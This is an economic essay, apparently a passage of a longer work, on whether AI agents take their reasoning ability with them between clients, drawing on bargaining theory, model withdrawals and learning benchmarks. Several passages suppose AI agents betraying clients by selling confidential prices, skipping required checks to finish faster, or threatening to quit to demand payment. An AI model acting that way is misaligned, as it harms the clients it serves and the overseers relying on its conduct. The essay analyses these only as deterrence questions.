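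The entrepreneur can use this to bargain. In the 1991 working-paper version, Hart and Moore give an example in which a project earns 10 in each period and the machines are worth nothing without the entrepreneur. Suppose the contract requires the entrepreneur to pay the investor 8 out of the second period's earnings. If the entrepreneur walks out just before that period starts, the two have to renegotiate. Hart and Moore assume that each side is equally likely to make the decisive offer, so the entrepreneur ends up with 5 instead of 2. An investor who foresees this will lend less, and some profitable projects won't get funding.

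The threat works because the investor can't get the skill from anyone else. If the invoice agent walked out, its client could start another copy of the same model that afternoon. The agent's general reasoning is then more like the machines. Its owner can sell, lend, copy or withdraw it, and could in principle pledge it to a lender. The agent could still threaten to withhold whatever only it knows about the client, but that is relationship-specific capability, not general capability.

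A machinist's brain comes with the machinist, but an agent's weights also need somebody to run them on suitable chips. Epoch AI notes that such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeds supply. The party that controls the weights and the party that controls the computers may therefore be separate, and either could stop the agent from reasoning. An agent that pays for its own operation, of the kind Qu and colleagues describe, would still depend on a hosting company being willing to take its money.

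### Three things "the agent" can mean

Whether an agent is separable from its reasoning depends partly on what counts as the agent. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six ways of thinking about an AI self: as weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or a system that includes its surroundings. Much of this debate is about which of these, if any, could be a mind. What an agent takes with it is a more practical question, and three meanings of "agent" are enough to answer it.

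If the agent is the weights, nobody can separate it from its reasoning ability, because the weights produce that ability. But weights don't leave a client in any ordinary sense. The same weights were serving thousands of other clients all along, and the old client can keep renting them, so it would be wrong to say that the agent "took" its reasoning to the next client.

The agent could instead be one running copy of the model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of running copy. A physical instance is a particular piece of hardware running the model for a period of time, while a virtual instance is the model as it runs on a single conversation, regardless of the hardware. A copy has its reasoning ability for as long as it runs, but it usually ends with the task, and the next client starts a new one.

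An engineer could save the conversation and continue it at the next client. The same model would rebuild its internal state by rereading the text, but a different model would build a different state. *Where is the Mind?* argues that this internal state connects the parts of a conversation much more richly than the transcript alone could. It therefore favors the view that each virtual instance is a separate individual, so a conversation that switches models would involve more than one individual.

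Most people who talk about an invoice agent changing clients mean a character with a name, instructions and memories that runs on a rented model. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a similar view. *Where is the Mind?* describes his view as treating the individual as a thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. A thread can survive a change of model, but its reasoning ability changes with the model. The same character could run on Claude Opus 5.5 one week and on a small open-weight model the next.

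A client might not accept that an agent is still the same one after its model changes, even if it keeps its name and notes. *This Is So Claude!* also describes an account in which an AI system persists only if it remains equally trustworthy in the same contexts, whatever it physically runs on. A company whose invoice agent started misreading totals after the change would probably agree with that account.

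| What "the agent" means | Can anyone separate it from its reasoning ability? | Does it leave one client for another? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No | No, they serve many clients at once |
| One running copy | Not while it runs | Rarely, because it usually ends with the task |
| A character with memories on a rented model | Yes, by changing the model or cutting off access | Yes |

The argument works only if the same thing is inseparable from its reasoning ability and also leaves one client for another. Nothing in the table meets both conditions. The argument sounds plausible because "the agent" means the weights in the third step and the character in the fourth. A character whose owner also had a lawful copy of the weights, and computers to run them on, would come close to meeting both conditions. But that depends on what the owner has, which can differ between agents that reason equally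 well.

### Access that others can cut off

In June 2026, many agents lost the model they ran on within hours of a US government order. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. On June 12, the government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so American customers lost access too. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and customers could use Fable 5 again from July 1.

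An agent that ran on Fable 5 kept its notes, instructions and permissions during those 19 days, but had to reason with another model. Anthropic's other models remained available, so many agents could presumably carry on. How much ability they lost depended on the task. The order followed a report in which Fable 5 had identified certain software flaws. When Anthropic tried weaker models on those flaws, Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were among those that found them too, so an agent doing that task would have lost no ability by switching to an older model.

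A withdrawal like this affects every client at once, so it doesn't necessarily change how much an agent loses by leaving one. Suppose the invoice agent produces 100 a day for its present company and 55 a day elsewhere, and an older model lowers its output by 10 wherever it works. It then produces 90 a day at its present company and 45 elsewhere, so it still loses 45 a day by leaving. The order showed that a decision by people outside the relationship can take away an agent's reasoning ability even if the agent doesn't leave any client.

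A party loses more by leaving when its access depends on who the counterparty is. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are built on the same model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved organizations for defensive cybersecurity. When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead, so the model doing the reasoning can change partway through a conversation.

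Suppose an agent that uses Mythos 5 does security work worth 100 a day for an approved organization. At a company without approval, it would have to use Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 for blocked requests, and its work might be worth 60. The missing 40 comes from general capability, since any company with software to protect could use it, but the agent can't take it along. OpenAI also initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

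By contrast, an order like the one of June 12 couldn't remove a downloadable, open-weight model from the machines of people who already had the file. An agent's owner can store the weights, move them between hosting companies or run them at home. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. If that is still true, an agent in December 2026 is fairly certain to keep roughly the reasoning ability that the best models had at the end of 2025.

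An agent gives up some ability in exchange for that security. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, finds that the gap between open-weight and closed models reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before. The invoice agent might do just as well with a model that is a year behind, because reading invoices doesn't require a frontier model. An agent that finds flaws in software or does original research would give up much more by relying on a model that nobody can withdraw.

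### What general ability is worth when others have it too

The invoice agent needs both its reasoning and its login to produce anything, so how hard each is to replace is a better guide to the effect of its departure. The client can rent the same base model within minutes, but a newcomer may need weeks to find out who approves what.

General ability also keeps getting cheaper to replace. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of graduate-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), bases the general trend on five benchmarks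 in mathematics, science and games of skill.

The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% per quarter at first and by 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology remove it. An agent may therefore have an ability that nobody else can offer, but probably for months rather than years. Even if the agent could lawfully take a copy of the weights, the copy would lose market value in the same way. It would read invoices as well as before, but a year later a client could buy the same work for about a thirteenth of the price.

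The fall in price may look steeper than it is for two reasons. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. A reader also pointed out in a comment on their article that AI companies use investors' money to sell at a loss, so lower prices may partly reflect a subsidy as well as better technology. Neither seems likely to account for most of a 13-fold drop every year.

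The leading AI companies are also closely matched. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on the Arena leaderboard, which rates models by people's votes using a system inspired by chess ratings. Anthropic led OpenAI by 22 points, which under the usual chess formula means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. A client that lost access to one of these companies' models could get something similar from a competitor.

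*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models an economy in which every firm can use the same AI. People in the model differ in how much they know, and those who know less try problems first and pass the ones they can't solve to those who know more. The AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same knowledge, so no agent can earn a premium for knowing more than the others. A firm that replaces a person with an agent rents one unit of computing power at the market price, and the rent goes to whoever owns the computers.

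Knowledge that the shared AI lacks is still valuable. If the AI knows about as much as ordinary workers did before its arrival, the most knowledgeable people gain, because they can leave routine work to it and concentrate on problems it can't solve. The shared model also lacks the invoice agent's notes, although these are valuable only at one company. This reverses the second step of the argument, because the agent's knowledge of its present client may be what distinguishes it from its rivals, while the ability it can use anywhere is one its rivals also have.

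The counterargument is that the best general ability is still scarce. Ide and Talamàs assume in their model that every firm has access to the same AI, but some firms lack access to Mythos 5, and some lacked access to GPT-5.6 when it first appeared. The newest models are also expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running frontier models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, even though any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. An agent that can use such a model when its rivals can't has an advantage, and reasoning may then be its most valuable asset.

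But this kind of scarcity exists because somebody restricts access, and whoever restricts it can also decide whether the agent keeps it.

| Who can use the model | Can the agent count on it after departure? | Does it give the agent an advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who downloads it | Yes, if somebody provides the computing power | Little, because rivals have it too |
| Anyone who pays the developer | Yes, unless the developer or a government cuts off access | Little, except over rivals who can't afford it |
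| Approved organizations only | Only if the next counterparty also has approval | Yes, while few others have it |
| One owner only | Only if the owner agrees | Yes, but mainly for the owner |

The more certain an agent is to keep its reasoning ability, the less that ability tends to set it apart from other agents. The exception would be an agent that owned a strong model nobody else had and the computers to run it, but today only developers are in that position. A developer that stops serving one customer keeps its most valuable asset, so the first four steps of the argument describe the company behind an agent better than the agent itself.

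When many agents offer the same skills, competition lowers what an agent can earn at its next client, but not how much useful work it can do there.

### Why a portable asset can still leave a large loss

Even if reasoning ability always left with the agent and were worth more than everything else the agent had, the agent could still lose a lot by leaving if the rest were withheld. The loss is the difference between the value of staying and the value outside, and the size of the portable part doesn't determine that difference.

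The table shows the daily output of three agents. When it leaves, each agent can take its reasoning ability, which is worth the same everywhere, but must leave behind some other assets, such as licensed data.

| Agent | Reasoning ability | Assets left behind | Value of staying | Outside value | Loss from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| B | 900 | 10 | 910 | 900 | 10 |
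| C | 900 | 400 | 1,300 | 900 | 400 |

Reasoning is the most valuable asset each of the three agents has. B's reasoning is worth ten times as much as A's, but A and B each lose 10 by leaving. C has the same reasoning ability as B but loses 40 times as much.

If reasoning can't produce anything without the other assets, withholding them does even more damage than in the table. Hart and Moore assume an extreme case, in which the entrepreneur can earn nothing without the project's machines. Nobody can take the entrepreneur's skill, and the project would fail without it, but the threat of losing the machines still makes the entrepreneur pay the investor something. This is the only penalty in the model, since the investor can't seize the entrepreneur's savings or have anyone sent to jail. In their theory of debt, then, withholding works as a threat even though skill is inalienable, which contradicts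 the argument's last step.

Human careers usually show the same effect in a less extreme form. Marshall's head clerk and many of the star analysts that Groysberg and colleagues studied could take everything they knew to a rival and still do worse there.

The argument has some merit when the next client can easily replace what the agent leaves behind. The invoice agent can't work without a mailbox and a ledger, but every company that might hire it has both, so it loses nothing by leaving the old ones behind. If its reasoning alone is worth 55 a day at any such company, its loss can't exceed 45 a day, whatever its present client withholds. General ability can therefore set a minimum for the outside value, as long as the agent keeps access to its model and the next client supplies the rest.

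An agent that reasons well can soon rebuild some of the assets it lost, but rebuilding takes time. If the invoice agent's output at its next client started 45 a day below its old level and the gap closed evenly over 20 working days, the agent would lose about 450 in total, or four and a half days of its old output. Reasoning can't replace assets that only somebody else can grant, such as a license or access to a supplier's confidential prices. If the next client doesn't have the credit ratings, the agent loses the 15 a day that they were worth until somebody pays for them.

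For an agent that keeps its own earnings, a relationship can even become more important when general ability is cheap. In the earlier bargaining example, the going rate was 55 a day and the agent earned 70. It produced 30 a day more than a newcomer without its notes, and its half of that difference was the extra 15.

Suppose competition then cuts the going rate for general ability from 55 to 5. The newcomer now costs 50 a day less, but the agent's best alternative also pays 50 a day less. The agent's advantage over the newcomer is still 30 a day, as long as the company doesn't have its notes, so its pay is 5 plus 15, or 20. It would still lose 15 by leaving, but that is now three quarters of its earnings instead of about a fifth. If the agent costs 5 a day to run, that 15 is its entire profit.

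## Whether leaving costs a more capable agent less

The invoice agent's loss of 45 a day lasts only until it has learned its next client's business. A more capable agent should learn faster, which reduces what it loses by cheating, but it also produces more, so it loses more on each day it spends relearning.

### When the loss outweighs the gain from betrayal

Suppose the agent could sell its client's supplier prices to a competitor. The sale would bring a one-off gain, and the client would then end the relationship. The prospect of leaving deters the agent if

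*s* × (L1 + L2 + … + L*T*) > G

*L1* is the output lost on the first day after the agent leaves, and *T* is the number of days until it has fully relearned elsewhere. The agent bears a share *s* of the lost output and gains *G* from the betrayal.

As before, a loss that starts at 45 a day and shrinks evenly to zero over 20 days totals 450. An agent that bears half of this loses 225, so it has a reason to refuse an offer of 150 for the supplier prices, but not an offer of 300.

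| Agent | Loss per day at first | Days to relearn | Total lost output | Agent's half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 45 | 20 | 450 | 225 |
| Learns ten times as fast | 45 | 2 | 45 | 22.5 |
| Also produces ten times as much | 450 | 2 | 450 | 225 |
| Also has ten times as much to relearn | 450 | 20 | 4,500 | 2,250 |

Faster learning alone cuts the agent's loss to 22.5, so even a small bribe would be worth taking. If the agent also produces ten times as much, its loss returns to 225. But such an agent probably handles larger sums and more valuable secrets, so it may also gain more by cheating. If that gain has grown from 150 to 1,500, the agent now does better by cheating, which it didn't at the start.

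When an agent's output and its gain from betrayal grow at the same rate, they cancel out, and only the relearning time affects how hard the agent is to deter. The agent is exactly as easy to deter as before if relearning takes just as long, but ten times harder to deter if relearning takes a tenth of the time.

The calculation assumes that the client always discovers the betrayal. If the client discovers only half of such betrayals, the expected loss falls from 225 to 112.5. The calculation also assumes that the agent finds a new client at once and that nobody warns that client. The loss from a few weeks without work could easily exceed the loss from relearning.

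The relationship must also be expected to continue. If the contract was about to end anyway, the agent would soon have to learn a new client's business, and cheating would only make it do so sooner. The agent must also give its payoff in three weeks as much weight as its payoff today.

Finally, the agent must be able to relearn everything it lost. In the earlier example, 15 of the 45 came from licensed credit ratings, which the agent can't replace by learning. Going without them for 100 days would reduce its output by 1,500, whether it relearned the rest in 20 days or in 2.

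### Why the loss may shrink

A more capable agent may need fewer examples to work out a company's own rules. The invoice agent took months to record which accounts its company uses, but a better model might infer most of them from a few pages of the ledger. An agent also has less to learn when companies use the same tools and file formats, and in a market with many clients, the next client resembles the present one.

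Some evidence suggests that strong models already need less help from past experience. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a short document about an earlier repair in the same project. Without it, five models fixed 20% to 53% of 99 bugs. The three weakest models improved by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points with the document. The two strongest did worse with every form of memory they received, by 2.0 to 9.1 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the document distracts a model that would have found the fault by itself. They ran each model only once for this comparison, and some of the differences amount to only a few bugs. If the pattern holds, a strong coding agent would lose little by leaving such records behind.

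A company's files can be harder to navigate than its code. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's records and gave agents eight tasks based on events at that firm. In half the runs, an agent got everything an employee in that job could see, which for some jobs was 775 files. In the other half, it got only the files an expert had picked for the task, typically about nine.

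The agents met 68.0% of the requirements with all the files and 76.7% with only the experts' selection. Once they had found the evidence they needed, they did about equally well in both conditions, so the difference came from the search. Having all the files lowered the score of the strongest of the three agents, Claude Opus 5, by 6.3 points, and that of the weakest, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 7.0 points. An experienced agent's notes would probably be a worse guide than an expert's selection, but they would also help with finding evidence.

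### How quickly agents learn something new

*EdgeBench* reports that the amount leading models improve in their first two hours on a task has doubled every three months. A larger share of newer models' attempts brought an improvement, so the gain did not come only from trying more often. If relearning time halved every three months, it would drop from 20 days to 2 in about ten months.

That step is uncertain, because improving twice as much in two hours is not the same as reaching a given level in half the time. On the full set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve, while the weaker DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 23.3 and 31.0. The stronger model learned more, or knew more to begin with, but both models took two hours to reach about three quarters of their 12-hour scores. Improvement also slowed over time, so the last part of an agent's loss may persist much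 longer than it would if the loss shrank at a steady rate.

Progress has been even greater on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to discover by acting. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored as high as 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

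These scores exaggerate the change in learning speed. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, counts the actions a player takes to explore and beat a game, then squares the player's efficiency relative to a human. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human therefore scores 1%, not 10%. Even so, the September models clearly learned these games far more efficiently than the March models.

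The result also depended on what the model could carry from one step to the next. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it kept only its own notes, and 98.6% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent might therefore learn more slowly if its next client used different software, even with the same model.

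Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of models in *Learn2Play Bench*, using 20 new text games with deliberately odd rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and working hard does not. Agents played each game five or ten times and could use what they had learned in earlier attempts. The table gives scores for six of the eleven models, all running in the same software, on a scale of about 100.

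| Model | Average score | Points gained per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.1 | 5.88 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.1 | 6.30 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.2 | 4.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.6 | 3.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22.3 | 1.83 |

Models with higher scores generally learned faster, but the highest-scoring model didn't learn the fastest. The software also affected how fast a model learned. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 3.71 points per attempt in the software that all eleven models used, and 5.66 in OpenAI's own Codex.

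An older test found no clear advantage for stronger models. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) had agents work through related problems in six fields, such as querying an unfamiliar database and forecasting sales. They ran each agent with and without its earlier experience and measured how much of the possible improvement the experience brought. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 achieved 19.5%, a difference that could be chance. Gemini 3 Flash achieved 16.4% and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro 6.2%, a difference less likely to be chance. These models predate the jump on ARC-AGI-3, so newer ones may show a different pattern.

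Together, the tests are good evidence that newer models learn unfamiliar games and tasks faster. They can't show how many days an agent would need at a new company, because companies often respond more slowly than games. If head office takes a week to answer a query, even a more capable agent has to wait a week. It can learn how the company closes its books only when the books close, usually once a month. These delays set a minimum relearning time that better models can't reduce much, unless the company has written the answers down.

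How well an agent recovers also depends on what it has to relearn. When Huang and colleagues changed their simulated workplaces without notice, the advantage agents got from having a memory initially fell by about 36 points, both when things had moved and when a procedure required different tools. By the fourth affected task, agents had regained almost all of that advantage where things had moved, but were still 8.7 points short where the tools had changed. The two kinds of change occurred in different workplaces, so the comparison is rough. A departing agent would also face a larger change than any of these.

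### Why the loss may grow

An agent can lose only what it has learned. In the same simulated workplaces, memory helped leading models far more than the weakest ones. So if agents forgot everything when they left, a weak agent would lose little, while a strong one would lose most of its advantage over a newcomer.

Better models can also consider more of their experience at once. *EdgeBench* compared two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 that differed only in how much text they could consider at once. The version with five times the capacity scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve, even though both could store notes in files.

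Clients also give more capable agents more to learn. A company might let a reliable invoice agent negotiate payment terms, then manage the cash balance, then deal with the auditors. Each job has its own people, rules and history. If the agent learns ten times as fast but has ten times as much to relearn, it still needs 20 days, as in the last row of the first table. None of these studies measured how much more companies entrust to better agents, so this part of the case is based only on reasoning.

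The loss from leaving seems more likely to shrink in work whose rules a newcomer can look up or test, such as coding and sorting standard invoices, because better models are likely to recover faster there. The loss is more likely to last where knowledge comes slowly, from particular people and rare events. A capable agent could lose a lot of output by leaving such a job, because it produces a lot there and can't relearn quickly elsewhere.

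### Learning for the next client

An agent can reduce its loss from leaving in advance by choosing what to learn. Suppose it has time to learn only one of two lessons. A local lesson would add 10 units a day to its output at its present client and nothing elsewhere, while a general lesson would add 6 units a day anywhere. If *p* is the chance that the agent will still be with this client when it uses the lesson, the local lesson would add 10*p* units a day on average, which is more than the general lesson would add only if *p* is above 0.6.

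Lazear's workers face the same choice, but an agent that writes its own notes faces it with every entry. It can record that this company books fuel surcharges as transport, or how to find out which account any company uses. An agent that expects to leave soon will prefer the general note. It then produces less for its current client and has less to lose by betraying that client. A client that notices may expect the relationship to end and shorten the contract, which gives the agent even less reason to learn anything specific to that client. A longer contract could reverse this if both sides believe it will last.

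A further test in Learn2Play shows that agents differ in how well they learn general lessons. Li and colleagues compared games that stayed the same at every attempt with versions that kept the rules but changed the characters, objects or layout.

| Model | Points gained per attempt, same game | Points gained per attempt, changing game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
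| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Claude Sonnet 5 learned fastest when nothing changed, but slowest when the details changed. In a game about pleasing one's boss, it tested each new boss's preferences from scratch, while Claude Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses. Agents that did badly in changing games sometimes remembered what had worked but not why, for example choosing the same position on a menu after the menu had changed. A client that watched Sonnet 5 in one workplace would think it was the better learner, but Opus 5 would probably lose less by leaving.

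Learning general lessons may also take effort that the current job doesn't reward. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) finds that agents often fail to discover how their surroundings work, because developers typically optimize them to finish each task in as few steps as possible. An agent preparing to leave would have to explore more than its current task requires, and its client might see the extra steps in the logs. These experiments did not vary how long an agent expected to stay, so they show that some agents can learn portable lessons, but not that agents choose to learn them when they expect to leave.

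### Lost output without a lost payoff

This assumes that the agent bears part of the loss. If *s* is zero, the left side of the condition is zero too, however much output falls. The agent in the last row of the first table would then cause a loss of 4,500 by leaving but bear none of it. Most of today's agents are in this position, because they keep none of what they earn.

G need not be money. An agent without earnings may have no use for a bribe either, but if it acts to finish its task quickly, it gains by skipping a check that its client requires. If it doesn't also value keeping the client, the prospect of losing the relationship gives it no reason to do the check.

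An agent can also receive a payoff from its work without caring about continuing. If nothing after the current task counts toward its goals, a loss of 225 over the next month can't outweigh even a small gain from betraying the client today. This could easily be true of a running copy that ends with the task, since any later loss would fall on copies that took no part in the betrayal. The prospect of that loss wouldn't deter such an agent even if it learned slowly and had no other client to go to.

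The loss may still discourage betrayal if some of it falls on the vendor. If the vendor bears half of the 450, it has a reason to train the agent well, check its work and withdraw it if it misbehaves. The vendor may lose much more than 225, because its other clients use the same model and could leave when they hear about the betrayal. An agent that acts to protect its vendor's profit, as the sellers in the equipment experiment did, would take that loss into account. But such an agent might also betray a client when the betrayal would be profitable for the vendor.

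### What lock-in costs the counterparty

A client can try to increase what an agent loses by leaving. It might keep its rules in a format that no other company uses, require homemade tools, or forbid the agent to take general notes. Suppose such measures raise the agent's relearning time at its next client from 2 days to 20, so that its own loss rises from 22.5 to 225, but also make the work clumsier and reduce output by 5 a day. Over 250 working days, the client gives up 1,250 in output to deter betrayals that would gain the agent between 22.5 and 225. The measures are worthwhile only if the client would otherwise lose more than 1,250 a year to those betrayals.

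The same measures make the client dependent on the agent, because a replacement also has to learn the odd format and the homemade tools. If the replacement starts 30 a day behind and catches up steadily over 20 days, the client loses 300, compared with 30 if it catches up in 2 days. The agent, or the vendor that controls it, could threaten to quit and demand almost 300 to stay. The threat would be most effective just before the books close, when even a few bad days are expensive.

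Keeping a copy of the agent's notes reduces this dependence and may let the client use a less capable replacement. *ExperienceIndex* (2026) gave the small model GPT-5-Mini records of how the stronger Gemini 3 Flash had solved earlier tasks. With these records, GPT-5-Mini performed about as well as the stronger model, at much lower cost. A short guide to the company's files would also help, since the agents in Hua and Lian's experiment did well once they found the right files. The client can do both without making its own work clumsier.

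Lock-in also stops working as a deterrent if the client uses it to cut the agent's pay, because the agent then has little left to lose.

For an agent with its own earnings, a deposit would be simpler. The client could hold back 225 of the agent's pay and release it at the end of the contract if the agent had not cheated. This would deter the same betrayals as 20 days of relearning, without awkward tools or lost output, and it would work however fast the agent learned. But the client could keep the money by falsely accusing the agent of cheating, so a third party both sides trust would have to hold it.
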